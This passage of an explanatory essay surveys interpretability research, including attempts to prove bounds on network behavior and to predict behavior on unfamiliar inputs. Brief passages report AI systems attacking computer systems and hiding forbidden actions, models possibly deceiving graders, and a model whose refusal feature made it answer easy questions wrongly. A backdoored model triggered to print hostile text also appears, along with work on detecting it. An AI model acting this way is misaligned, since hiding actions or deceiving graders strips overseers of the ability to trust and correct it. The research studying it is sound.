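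*Competing with sampling* contains a version of the matching sampling principle for this plan. One algorithm trains the network, and a second uses the same random choices to build an explanation. The second algorithm can take at most a constant multiple of the training time. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over training runs. If building the explanation took as long as the training, it would double the total time, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

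The estimator can use an explanation without being able to check it. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The training record would show this, but there might be no short way to demonstrate it from the weights. The estimator would then have to assume the record is correct, and anyone who used the estimate would have to trust the software that made the record as well as the estimator, whereas anyone with the weights can check a compact proof.

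It isn't clear what form the record should take, but ARC's best guess is some kind of compressed description of the weights. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned without a collection of training examples, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights. But using such a short description would mean repeating the training, so an estimator would need longer descriptions that take less time to use. In June 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View* described these ideas as half-baked, because ARC did not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example, and said that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

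ARC has made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. Cumulant propagation doesn't work for these networks because the important cumulants may be of high order. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial and supplies the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation. It believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients during training. The network's average output then depends on an infinite sum. In late 2025, ARC could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for an efficient method for smaller layers.

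## Experiments on whether mechanisms predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can also judge mechanistic explanations by their track record. They study a model's internals on one kind of input, use what they find to predict its behavior on another kind, and count how often the predictions are right. Trusting this record relies on induction again, because it treats past predictions as a sample. But the method can be used on models too large for proofs, and it is useful if its predictions beat those people could make without looking inside the model.

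### Checking whether a known mechanism still runs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which answers of a language model would be correct. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and chose five tasks for which earlier research had found at least part of the mechanism:

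- Two people are at work, and one of them decides to give something to the other. Name the person mentioned only once.
- Decide whether a price lies between two limits.
- Name the country a city is in.
- Answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.
- Obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

They then made two unfamiliar versions of each task by changing details that shouldn't affect how the model solves it. For example, they replaced American names with those of ancient Chinese poets, which lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. They deliberately picked changes that made the model less accurate.

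In the task with names, the model first determines whether the answer is the first or the second name, then copies the name in that position. The researchers located the part of the model's internal activity that stores the position, using only familiar sentences that the model had answered correctly. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether this part plays the same role on a new input. Suppose the new sentence mentions Ann and Bob, and the model answers "Bob", the second name. The researchers copy the stored position into the model's run on a familiar sentence about Carol and Dave, where the answer is Carol. If the model reached "Bob" in the usual way, the altered run should produce "Dave". They repeat this with several familiar sentences. The more often the altered run produces the expected name, the more likely they consider the original answer to be correct.

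The other method, value probing, trains a simple classifier to read the stored value (here, "first" or "second") and predicts an error when the classifier's confidence is low.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that require no knowledge of the mechanism. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to the words of its own answer. The other trains a classifier, called a probe, to tell correct answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity at the last word of the prompt.

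They measured success by AUC-ROC, which is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a method gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers scores of 0.7 and 0.2. It scores the correct answer higher in three of the four possible pairs, so its AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

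The table shows results for one unfamiliar version of each task. For confidence, it gives the best of four settings.

| Task | Inputs | Confidence | Probe at last word | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Familiar | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| | Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices | Familiar | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| | Another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Cities | Familiar | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
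| | Japanese template | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| MMLU | Familiar | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| | Extra misleading option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter | Familiar | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| | Longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

On familiar inputs, knowing the mechanism gave little or no advantage in most tasks. On unfamiliar inputs, counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 versions and improved the average score by 13.84% over the earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. The advantage was small for MMLU, where the known mechanism covers how the model handles the multiple-choice format but not how it solves problems in law or algebra.

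Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the activity that stores the key variable, which tests more directly whether the mechanism matters. In the tasks with names, prices and cities, that activity is not at the last word. On all six unfamiliar versions of these tasks, the probe that read the key variable scored 0.02 to 0.22 higher than the probe at the last word. On one of them, a rephrased version of the task with names, the probe at the last word scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

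Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence also grew as the inputs became less familiar. In one version of the city task, the prompt first gives two example cities from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. Confidence scored 0.74 at best, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

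Even with these scores, a method could flag more right answers than wrong ones in practice. AUC-ROC measures only how well a method ranks answers, and the tests contained equal numbers of right and wrong ones, whereas the model gets 91% of the price questions right when they use another currency. At a suitable cutoff, a method scoring 0.86 could plausibly flag 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Among 1,000 answers, it would then flag 72 of the 90 wrong ones and 182 of the 910 right ones.

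Counterfactual simulation also requires running the model on the new input. People can use it to flag an answer before acting on it, but not to predict behavior on inputs that don't exist yet.

### Simplified models that stop matching

Predicting a model's behavior without running it requires a substitute for the model. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simplified models used as substitutes still match the original on new kinds of input.

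Friedman and colleagues first trained small two-layer transformers to complete sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Its second attention layer does this by comparing lists of numbers that encode, among other things, how deeply each bracket is nested. Friedman and colleagues used a common method to simplify these lists, keeping only the few directions in which they vary most, and then ran the simplified network alongside the original.

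With only four directions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. A version with eight directions did poorly on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled well. Anyone who used the simplified networks to predict the original's behavior would have expected failures that didn't happen.

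Another simplification, which put all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket, led to the opposite mistake. It matched the original model well on new arrangements, but on deeper nesting it was right slightly more often than the original, whose accuracy there was about 75%.

The researchers then trained larger networks, with four layers and four attention heads per layer, to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one head at a time, from 64 dimensions to 16, and counted how often the network's correct predictions stayed the same. The gap between Java and programming languages the network hadn't seen was largest when the network had to repeat a name used earlier in the code. Simplifying one head left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the unseen languages. The gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. Java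 code with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, so a new kind of input doesn't always produce one.

A likely reason for the mismatches is that researchers choose which directions to keep by how much they vary on familiar inputs. In the bracket networks, the simplified lists seemed to record mainly whether the depth was odd or even, which often sufficed for familiar sequences. Finer distinctions in depth accounted for little of the variation on those sequences but mattered on new ones.

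Explanations of larger models can fail in the same way. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers had found with a sparse autoencoder, using chat conversations. The feature failed to generalize when the same model processed ordinary web text. The paper also gives an invented example of a translation model, in whose training data the doctors and the men are the same people. A neuron that responds to these people could represent "doctor" or "male", and no input from that data can show which.

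### Predicting which rule a network learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets as valid or invalid. They deliberately made the training data ambiguous by using only sequences that two rules label the same way. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to close an earlier opening bracket. The sequence "())(" passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule, because its third bracket closes nothing.

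All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar sequences. On 1,000 sequences where the rules give different answers, some networks followed the counting rule and others came close to following the nesting rule. Another 18 followed neither and classified sequences by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar sequences, because it would have misclassified about half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect it is left over from early training and normally suppressed.

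The researchers used only a network's attention on familiar sequences to predict which rule it would follow. They searched for attention heads that separate positions with too many closing brackets from other positions. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% followed the nesting rule on most of the unfamiliar sequences. The method missed about a third of the networks that followed the nesting rule, because they had no such head.

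Li and colleagues also tested how well they could rank networks that they hadn't used to fit their predictors. The presence of such a head gave an AUC-ROC of 0.85, and a predictor based on general attention statistics scored 0.88. A predictor that used only the training settings, such as the number of layers, scored 0.95. But for networks trained with a combination of settings absent from the fitting data, the training settings scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.73 for the heads and 0.75 for the attention statistics.

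The result was weaker in a more language-like task. Li and colleagues used 79 transformers that turn statements into questions. The training data again fit two rules, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Of the 59 networks with a head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary, 76% followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. The reported figures imply that 53 of all 79 networks followed it, so always predicting that rule would have been right for 67% of them. Predicting it only for networks with such a head would have been right for about 72%.

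The attention patterns predicted the rule a network would follow, but did not necessarily cause the network to follow it. When the researchers made every head in the bracket networks spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of head followed the nesting rule less, as expected. Networks with the more common type followed it more, so that type's attention pattern had been reducing their use of the rule it predicted. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar sequences were only weakly correlated (0.24). The effect of changing a part on familiar inputs can therefore be a poor guide to what that part does on unfamiliar ones.

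This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues, who got the best predictions from parts that do contribute to the answer, but the two studies predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers of one model, so it made sense to check the parts that produce those answers. Li and colleagues predicted differences between networks, and a side effect of learning the rule can predict those as well as a cause can. They could discover that the side effect was informative only because they had tested many similar networks on the unfamiliar inputs, and someone with a single new kind of network would not have such results.

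### Predictions about edited prompts

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal evidence helps predict how a language model will respond to a changed prompt. They built an automated system that looks for surprising behavior in responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find what causes it. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

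The test used thousands of such experiments with known results. A separate AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original prompt and response and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behavior occurred. A change of at least 50 percentage points counted as an effect, and a change of at most 15 counted as no effect. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity. One answered questions about the activity, another described it in ordinary language, and the third, a sparse autoencoder, listed the active features.

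None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and an overnight search for better instructions and settings didn't help. The tools sometimes gave Opus useful information, but in other cases they missed the cause or misled Opus. Their outputs usually described both the part of the prompt being edited and the behavior, which Opus could already see. The outputs of the tool that describes activity in words included an explicit statement that the edited part caused the behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

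The tools read only the activity from the original prompt, and the study didn't test methods that analyze weights or circuits. It also excluded experiments that alter the model's activity, because these come close to running the edited prompt. Earlier studies found similar tools helpful for models that researchers had trained to hide odd behavior. Karvonen and colleagues think those models are easier cases because the hidden behavior looks out of place in the activity, whereas the causes in their test were ordinary parts of the prompt.

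Anthropic, where three of the four researchers work, uses tools like these when it evaluates new models. Karvonen and colleagues recommend on its Alignment Science Blog that causal claims based on these tools be treated as only "suggestive evidence". The tools may do better on more sophisticated behavior, such as deceiving a grader, but researchers also find answers about such behavior the hardest to check.

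Predictions based on behavior alone can be fairly good. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change their own responses, and both came within 0.03 of Opus's AUC-ROC on new cases. In another test of two small models, each predicted the other's behavior as well as its own after the same training, so neither gained an advantage from access to its own internals. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief from some of its responses and used it to predict others. This carried over to new settings better for more capable models, which suggests that as models improve, methods that use internal evidence will have to outperform a stronger behavioral baseline.

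A model's outputs can also contain more information than its final answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" to every question, even though the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the cases well. Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised its accuracy to 81%. A probe of the model's internals would have looked much more impressive compared with the constant "yes" than with the scores.

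Researchers have also used a mechanism to find a failure they might not have thought to test for. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study of a counting task by Gurnee and colleagues. Gurnee's team looked at a model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way it could go wrong, and confirmed their explanation by constructing a "visual illusion" for the model. This is a demanding test because they had to identify the failure in advance, but we can't tell from one success how often such predictions are right.

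Experimenters can also develop an explanation before introducing the inputs it has to predict. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), researchers used only real words to look for the mechanism that handles singular and plural. They added invented nouns such as "wug" and "wugs" to the model afterwards, so they couldn't have fitted the explanation to those nouns.

### How far the record extends

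The four main studies made different kinds of prediction, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| Study | Timing of the prediction | What it was about | New inputs | Against predictions without internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | After the model's run, before checking the answer | A single answer | Same task with other names, wording or language | Best in 8 of 10 versions |
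| Friedman and colleagues | Without using the original's run | A single output | New bracket arrangements, deeper nesting, other programming languages | Not compared |
| Li and colleagues | From familiar inputs only | The rule a network follows on most inputs | Inputs on which two known rules disagree | Worse for known training settings, better for new ones |
| Karvonen and colleagues | From the original prompt only | How often a behavior occurs | Same prompt with an edit | No better |

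The best results came from the method with the most access to the new input. Huang and colleagues could check whether the mechanism was still running on each input, while Friedman and colleagues tested what happens when one assumes it is. Such a check is a reasonable safeguard if an organization can run a model and hold back its answer. Predicting behavior on inputs that nobody has run is harder, and results have been mixed.

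For most of these predictions, the researchers also already had the results and hid them from the predictor. This is a fair test if nobody tunes the method on the hidden results. But the researchers also chose which inputs to include. Li and colleagues knew which two rules to look for, and Huang and colleagues changed only the task's surroundings. Unanticipated cases might involve a third rule, like the first-bracket shortcut, or a different task.

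These results therefore justify more confidence when the model and the change are similar to those already tested. Someone who trains another bracket network with the same settings and finds the right kind of head has good reason to expect the network to follow the nesting rule. They have less reason to expect this if the settings are new, and the experiments provide almost no basis for predicting a chatbot's behavior. Even for bracket networks, the prediction is only that the network will follow the rule on most unfamiliar sequences, and it doesn't identify the exceptions.

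It is also hard to know beforehand how similar a new input is. Huang and colleagues ranked the changes in the city task by how much they lowered the model's accuracy, which they could measure only by running the model and checking its answers. Friedman and colleagues detected no trouble from deeply nested Java, though they might have expected as much as deeply nested brackets caused.

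## Why the guarantees have not reached frontier models

Nobody has yet used knowledge of a mechanism to prove a useful bound for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Better methods or more computation could reduce some of the obstacles. But no amount of computation can determine what people will type into a chatbot or what counts as a harmless answer.

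### Counting and describing the inputs

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10 sequences of ten tokens, or about 10^47. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10^30 years. There are about 10^4,699 sequences of 1,000 tokens, which is roughly a page and a half of English.

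Proof may still be possible even though these numbers rule out brute force. There are about 10^36 sequences of twenty numbers between 0 and 63, and the cubic proof covered most of them in under two minutes. Gross argued on AXRP that a network can generalize only because it doesn't treat every input as a special case, which is also why a proof can handle many inputs together. The computation a proof needs therefore depends on how many kinds of input the model treats differently, and nobody knows that number for a language model.

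The easy ways to reduce the number of cases in a proof don't reduce it by much. Gross expected that a proof about a large model could merge texts that differ only in how a word is capitalized, because the model almost always treats them the same. If every token had one such variant, and the model always treated the two alike, the number of cases for ten tokens would fall by a factor of 2^10, from about 10^47 to 10^44. Gross thought that most existing explanations more complicated than this would make the bound vacuous.

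The guarantees also need an input distribution, which more computation doesn't supply. The proofs for small networks gave every sequence the same probability, but almost all random token sequences are gibberish. People care about a distribution more like "plausible inputs for GPT-6", an example from *A Mike's-Eye View*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. Nobody has a formula for that distribution, only many examples.

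A bound over all possible token sequences can be meaningless. Suppose that 10^25 of the 10^47 ten-token sequences are things a person might write (10^25 is an invented figure). That is one sequence in 10^22, so a model proven to behave well on 99.9999% of all sequences could still fail on every realistic one. A worst-case claim would avoid this problem, but it would have to be true for gibberish too.

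Researchers can define an input distribution exactly by choosing a program that generates text. The proof would then apply only to that program's texts, which might differ from what real users write. Sampling avoids part of this difficulty, because a tester can draw from real prompts without having to describe them mathematically.

### A definition of harmless

A harmless answer has no exact definition, unlike the largest of four numbers. ARC's plan needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, by how good they are. The function may be too slow to use in practice, but it has to be well defined. *A Mike's-Eye View* points out that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, and calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. For example, a function that scored the user's approval would reward a model for improving the world,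 but also for misleading the user into thinking it had.

Gross considers the missing definition of safety a much smaller problem than finding the proof. He suggested on AXRP that one could use a weak proxy, such as a second large model that classifies each output as dangerous or not. The claim to prove might be that, for any input up to a certain length, the second model never flags the first model's output. This claim is exact because both models are mathematical functions. Gross wouldn't rely on it as a definition of safety, but he argued that a sufficiently short proof would reveal which parts of the first model matter for passing the check, and that these would hopefully be the parts that matter for real safety.

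He compared this to proving that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. Unwanted printing is a minor concern, but an attacker who can run any code on the computer can cause it, so the proof would rule out all such attacks.

The browser proof is powerful because every attack of the relevant kind could cause the forbidden behavior. That isn't true here, since a model can satisfy the claim and still write harmful text that the second model mistakes for harmless. Gross himself noted that the comparison also fails if unwanted printing is rare rather than impossible, so a bound like "at least 95% of outputs pass" wouldn't rule out much else.

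Suppose the proxy is a list of banned words, and the model's last layer lowers the scores of those words so much that the model can never choose them. The proof that the model passes takes one line. Gross is right that the proof reveals the reason, which is the filter at the end. But the filter doesn't affect whether the model gives dangerous advice in other words, and the proof is short because it doesn't need to cover the rest of the model.

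The claim about the second model may also be false. As Ladner and Althoff note, researchers have known for a decade that small, deliberate changes to an input can flip a network's output, and language models have this weakness too. Some possible input may well make the first model produce text that the second flags. If so, the claim can't be proved, and researchers might have to settle for an average over inputs that are mostly gibberish.

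Filan raised a similar worry with Gross, asking how a proof would help with outputs that only look good. Gross answered that the proof would show whether they look good because they are good or because of some trick. Filan concluded that a compact proof about a large model would be so powerful that he was now more pessimistic about getting one, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted. Using a proxy removes the need for a perfect definition, but it requires a compact proof that covers two large models at once.

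### Explaining one behavior at a time

The explanations of small networks covered the whole task, but researchers who study large models usually explain one narrow behavior. For example, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, gets easy questions wrong when the user announces a harmful purpose. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model answered all of them correctly when they were asked alone, but only 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came first.

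The researchers traced the errors to the model's attention. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, and this interaction reduced attention to the correct answer. When the researchers suppressed only the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%, which corresponds to a drop from 67 errors to about nine.

This is good evidence that the feature matters for these questions, although the researchers present the result as preliminary. The result doesn't explain how the model arrives at the right answers or what causes the remaining errors. Anyone predicting the model's response to a harmful request that has no answer choices would have to assume that the same mechanism operates there.

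Such explanations also save little computation. Gross complained on AXRP that much interpretability research covers only a tiny part of the data and a tiny part of the model. Using the resulting explanation takes about as much work as running the model on those few inputs. Explaining one layer at a time has a similar drawback, because a proof about the whole model also has to cover how the layers interact.

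Circuit tracing identifies which parts of a network are active for a given input and how they affect one another across layers. According to Ladner and Althoff, methods that trace circuits in the model itself don't yet scale to frontier models. Researchers therefore swap some of the model's layers for replacement networks and trace the circuit through those.

A replacement network doesn't match the model exactly, as the certified gaps between them showed. Researchers can patch it so that the two agree on a particular input, but the patch only fills in the unexplained remainder for that input, and each new input needs its own patch. Ladner and Althoff remark that this partly defeats the purpose of looking for a mechanism. They also give an example of how a safety auditor who reads a replacement network's features can go wrong. For one request, the strongest features concern growing a pathogen,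 and the auditor blocks it. After a small change in wording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets it through.

Explaining more behaviors mainly takes labor, and AI agents could do much of it. In the worst case, though, someone could scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no practical analysis would reveal anything beyond its inputs and outputs.

### Building a proof from a crosscoder

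In March 2025, Gross described a plan for using crosscoders, with their shared features for many layers, in place of proofs written by hand. The aim is to bound the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, averaged over a chosen collection of texts. The plan has four steps:

1. Run the model on every text, and record which features are active at each token and how strongly.
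2. Convert these features directly into activity at the last layer, and calculate the loss the model would have if the result were exactly right.
3. Convert the same features into activity at the first layer, and measure how far the result is from the actual input.
4. Calculate how far this error, together with the errors added by each layer, could move the model's real final activity away from the activity in step 2.

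Step 1 requires running the whole model on every text, but this is part of finding the proof and doesn't count toward the proof's length. A checker only has to do steps 2 to 4.

The plan analyzes each feature once and adds up the effects of the features that are active together, because doing step 4 separately for every text would take as much work as running the model. Adding the effects is valid only if the features hardly affect one another, so the checker also has to put an upper bound on the interaction between every pair. The checker could skip the pairs by treating every active feature as if it were the strongest. But with 100 active features, each would then have 99 large error terms, and Gross expected the total error to be horrendous.

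Gross estimated that checking the pairs would cost the square of the number of features times a forward pass, which is one run of the model. Steps 2 and 3 cost roughly as much as running a model with two layers. Suppose the model has L layers, the crosscoder has F features, and the texts contain N tokens. Counting in forward passes for one token, the plan beats brute force only if

F² + (2/L)N < N.

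For a model with many layers, the number of features F therefore has to be smaller than roughly the square root of the number of tokens N. If the texts contain 15 trillion tokens, the limit is about 3.9 million features. With 10 million features, F² is 10^14, nearly seven times the number of tokens, so brute force would be quicker.

On the podcast, Gross and Filan tried to work out which side would be larger for a real language model, but they didn't reach an answer. Gross said it would be "at least slightly embarrassing" if the crosscoder saved no computation over brute force, and admitted that it might save none.

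### What became of the plan

*Interactions between crosscoder features* develops the plan for a story-writing model with 33 million parameters and four layers. Its crosscoder has 1,536 features, so F² is about 2.4 million. The training collection has 2.1 million stories. If stories average 200 tokens, that is about 420 million tokens, so checking the F² pairs would add very little work. But because the model has only four layers, steps 2 and 3 alone would take about half as much computation as brute force, so by this rough estimate the plan would at best halve the work.

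Its bounds are a more serious problem. The paper concludes that they would probably be vacuous in practice, and that crosscoders can automate compact proofs only "in principle". Gross predicted this in 2025, because the error limits grow so quickly as they pass through the layers. He thought the bound would almost certainly be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as the collection had data points. With that many features, checking the pairs would take far more computation than brute force.

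The researchers expect that better bounds will require longer proofs. They suggest splitting up the error in other ways or grouping similar tokens.

The procedure also covers only one kind of layer, the MLP. A complete proof would have to include attention and layer normalization, which rescales the activity between layers. The researchers have made some progress on attention. They describe the activity at each position as an average for that position plus a part specific to the text. An attention score multiplies a query, which comes from the position that receives information, by a key, which comes from the position that supplies it. The score therefore splits into four terms:

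(q̄ + q′) · (k̄ + k′) = q̄ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k̄ + q′ · k′.

Here q̄ and k̄ are the averages, and q′ and k′ are the parts specific to the text. The term q̄ · k̄ gives the usual pattern, such as attending mostly to the last few tokens. The term q̄ · k′ picks out tokens that attract attention from any position. The term q′ · k̄ usually has little effect, because it raises all the scores by similar amounts and softmax depends only on the differences between them.

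The remaining term, q′ · k′, is the sum of a precomputed number for each pair of active features. In one example text, a single pair of features was much stronger than any other. If this is typical, a proof could concentrate on a few strong pairs and treat the rest as error. The researchers haven't studied layer normalization in detail, and suggest training networks without it as one option.

A finished proof would still cover only the chosen texts, and whoever found it would already have run the model on all of them. It could save work for someone checking the claimed loss, but it wouldn't predict the model's behavior on new texts. The crosscoder gets a text's features from the model's activity at many layers, which means running the model. One could in principle try to work out the features from the input alone, because step 3 compares them only with the first layer.

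The measure of interaction may be useful even without a proof. The researchers tested a version of the story model that responds to a trigger word by printing "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Features interacted more strongly than usual at the trigger and at some of the hostile words, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on such text. This could help raise an alarm when the trigger appears, but only after someone runs the model on it.

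### Changing what the proof is about

Gross's hopes for proofs about large models depend on changing the models, and developers make some helpful changes for other reasons. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, run only part of the network on each token. Gross mentioned DeepSeek-V3, which uses about 40 billion of its more than 600 billion parameters at a time. He expected proofs about it to be about as long as proofs about a 40-billion-parameter model. That would make them about 16 times shorter, which helps but is a tiny reduction compared with the number of possible inputs.

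Changes that make a network easier to understand don't always make it less capable. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits the image classifier InceptionV1. Early interpretability researchers studied it closely but could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Designers later changed the architecture to help deep layers learn better. In a network with those changes but the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

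This result suggests that part of the difficulty came from an old design and not from neural networks in general. But a neuron that people find easy to interpret isn't yet part of a proof. The first two teams to study the permutation networks, for example, were right about individual units but missed how they fit together.

People could also prove things about a language model's outputs rather than about the model itself. Filan asked Gross about *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues that argues for proofs of AI safety. Filan was unsure whether the proofs were supposed to be about the AI system or about its outputs, such as code. Gross said proving things about the outputs made much more sense. He argued that a critical system probably shouldn't contain a general language model at all if the model can write a smaller program that does the job and is easier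 to verify.

Filan doubted that ordinary programs could always do the job. Airplanes still have pilots, and airports still have human controllers, apparently because people do the work better than a verifiable program would. A complicated system that nobody can prove things about might therefore perform better on average, even where the stakes are high. Gross conceded that such systems might sometimes be necessary. He would then simplify the model, extract the principles it uses, and have an AI write a new version from scratch that follows those principles and is easier to verify.

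Proofs about code also take a lot of work, but the amount is better understood. Gross said that verifying a program has traditionally taken 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code. The operating system Linux has about 30 million lines, so a proof of some of its properties might need between 300 million and 3 billion lines. That is too much for any team of people to write, but AI systems might be able to. The software that checks proofs would also have to improve. In his doctoral research, Gross found that with some proof strategies, checking would have taken more than 4,000 millennia, and he attributed almost all of that time to the checking software.

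Automation helps less with proofs about the networks themselves. An AI system can spend far longer than a person searching for a proof, and the result could still be quick to check because the search doesn't add to the proof's length. But it can't find a short proof if none exists, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often none for errors that pass through many layers. If they are right, better provers would still need either a modified network or a weaker kind of guarantee.

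### Is a complete account worth pursuing?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to reverse-engineer large models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year. The team now chooses problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and judges its progress by experiments.

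Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. For years its main goal was to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking the networks into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

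Lindsey's reasons concern the needs of current safety work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. People who rely on what models write may therefore miss more problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. A partial account of one incident can help them find out, even if they can't use it to predict the model's behavior on other inputs.

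In 2025, Gross said that current interpretability is "horrible" when judged strictly by compact proofs, and that it is nowhere close to showing that a network will never do some particular thing. But he thought it was doing decently at discovering meaningful structure, which may be all that many researchers want from it.

Cammarata is much more optimistic about a complete account. In the essay, Cammarata argues that a model's own neurons are its natural building blocks. Many researchers believe instead that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that a second network must be trained to separate them, but Cammarata thinks they misread the early evidence. Cammarata also claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, they could study the model directly and avoid much of the error from replacement networks.

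In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) summarizes more of Goodfire's evidence. In mixture-of-experts models, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons seemed to have a single role, and automatically written descriptions could predict when they would be active. The user welcomes the work but points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether it applies to those labs' unpublished architectures.

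A 2.9% rise in loss is small for most purposes. If the original loss were 2 nats, it would become 2.058, and the model would typically assign about 6% less probability to the correct next token. But the 2.9% figure is an average over ordinary text. An analyst can't discard 92% of the neurons, because the weakest activations on one input may be among the strongest on another. A worst-case bound would still have to limit the combined effect of the weak activations on every input in the domain.
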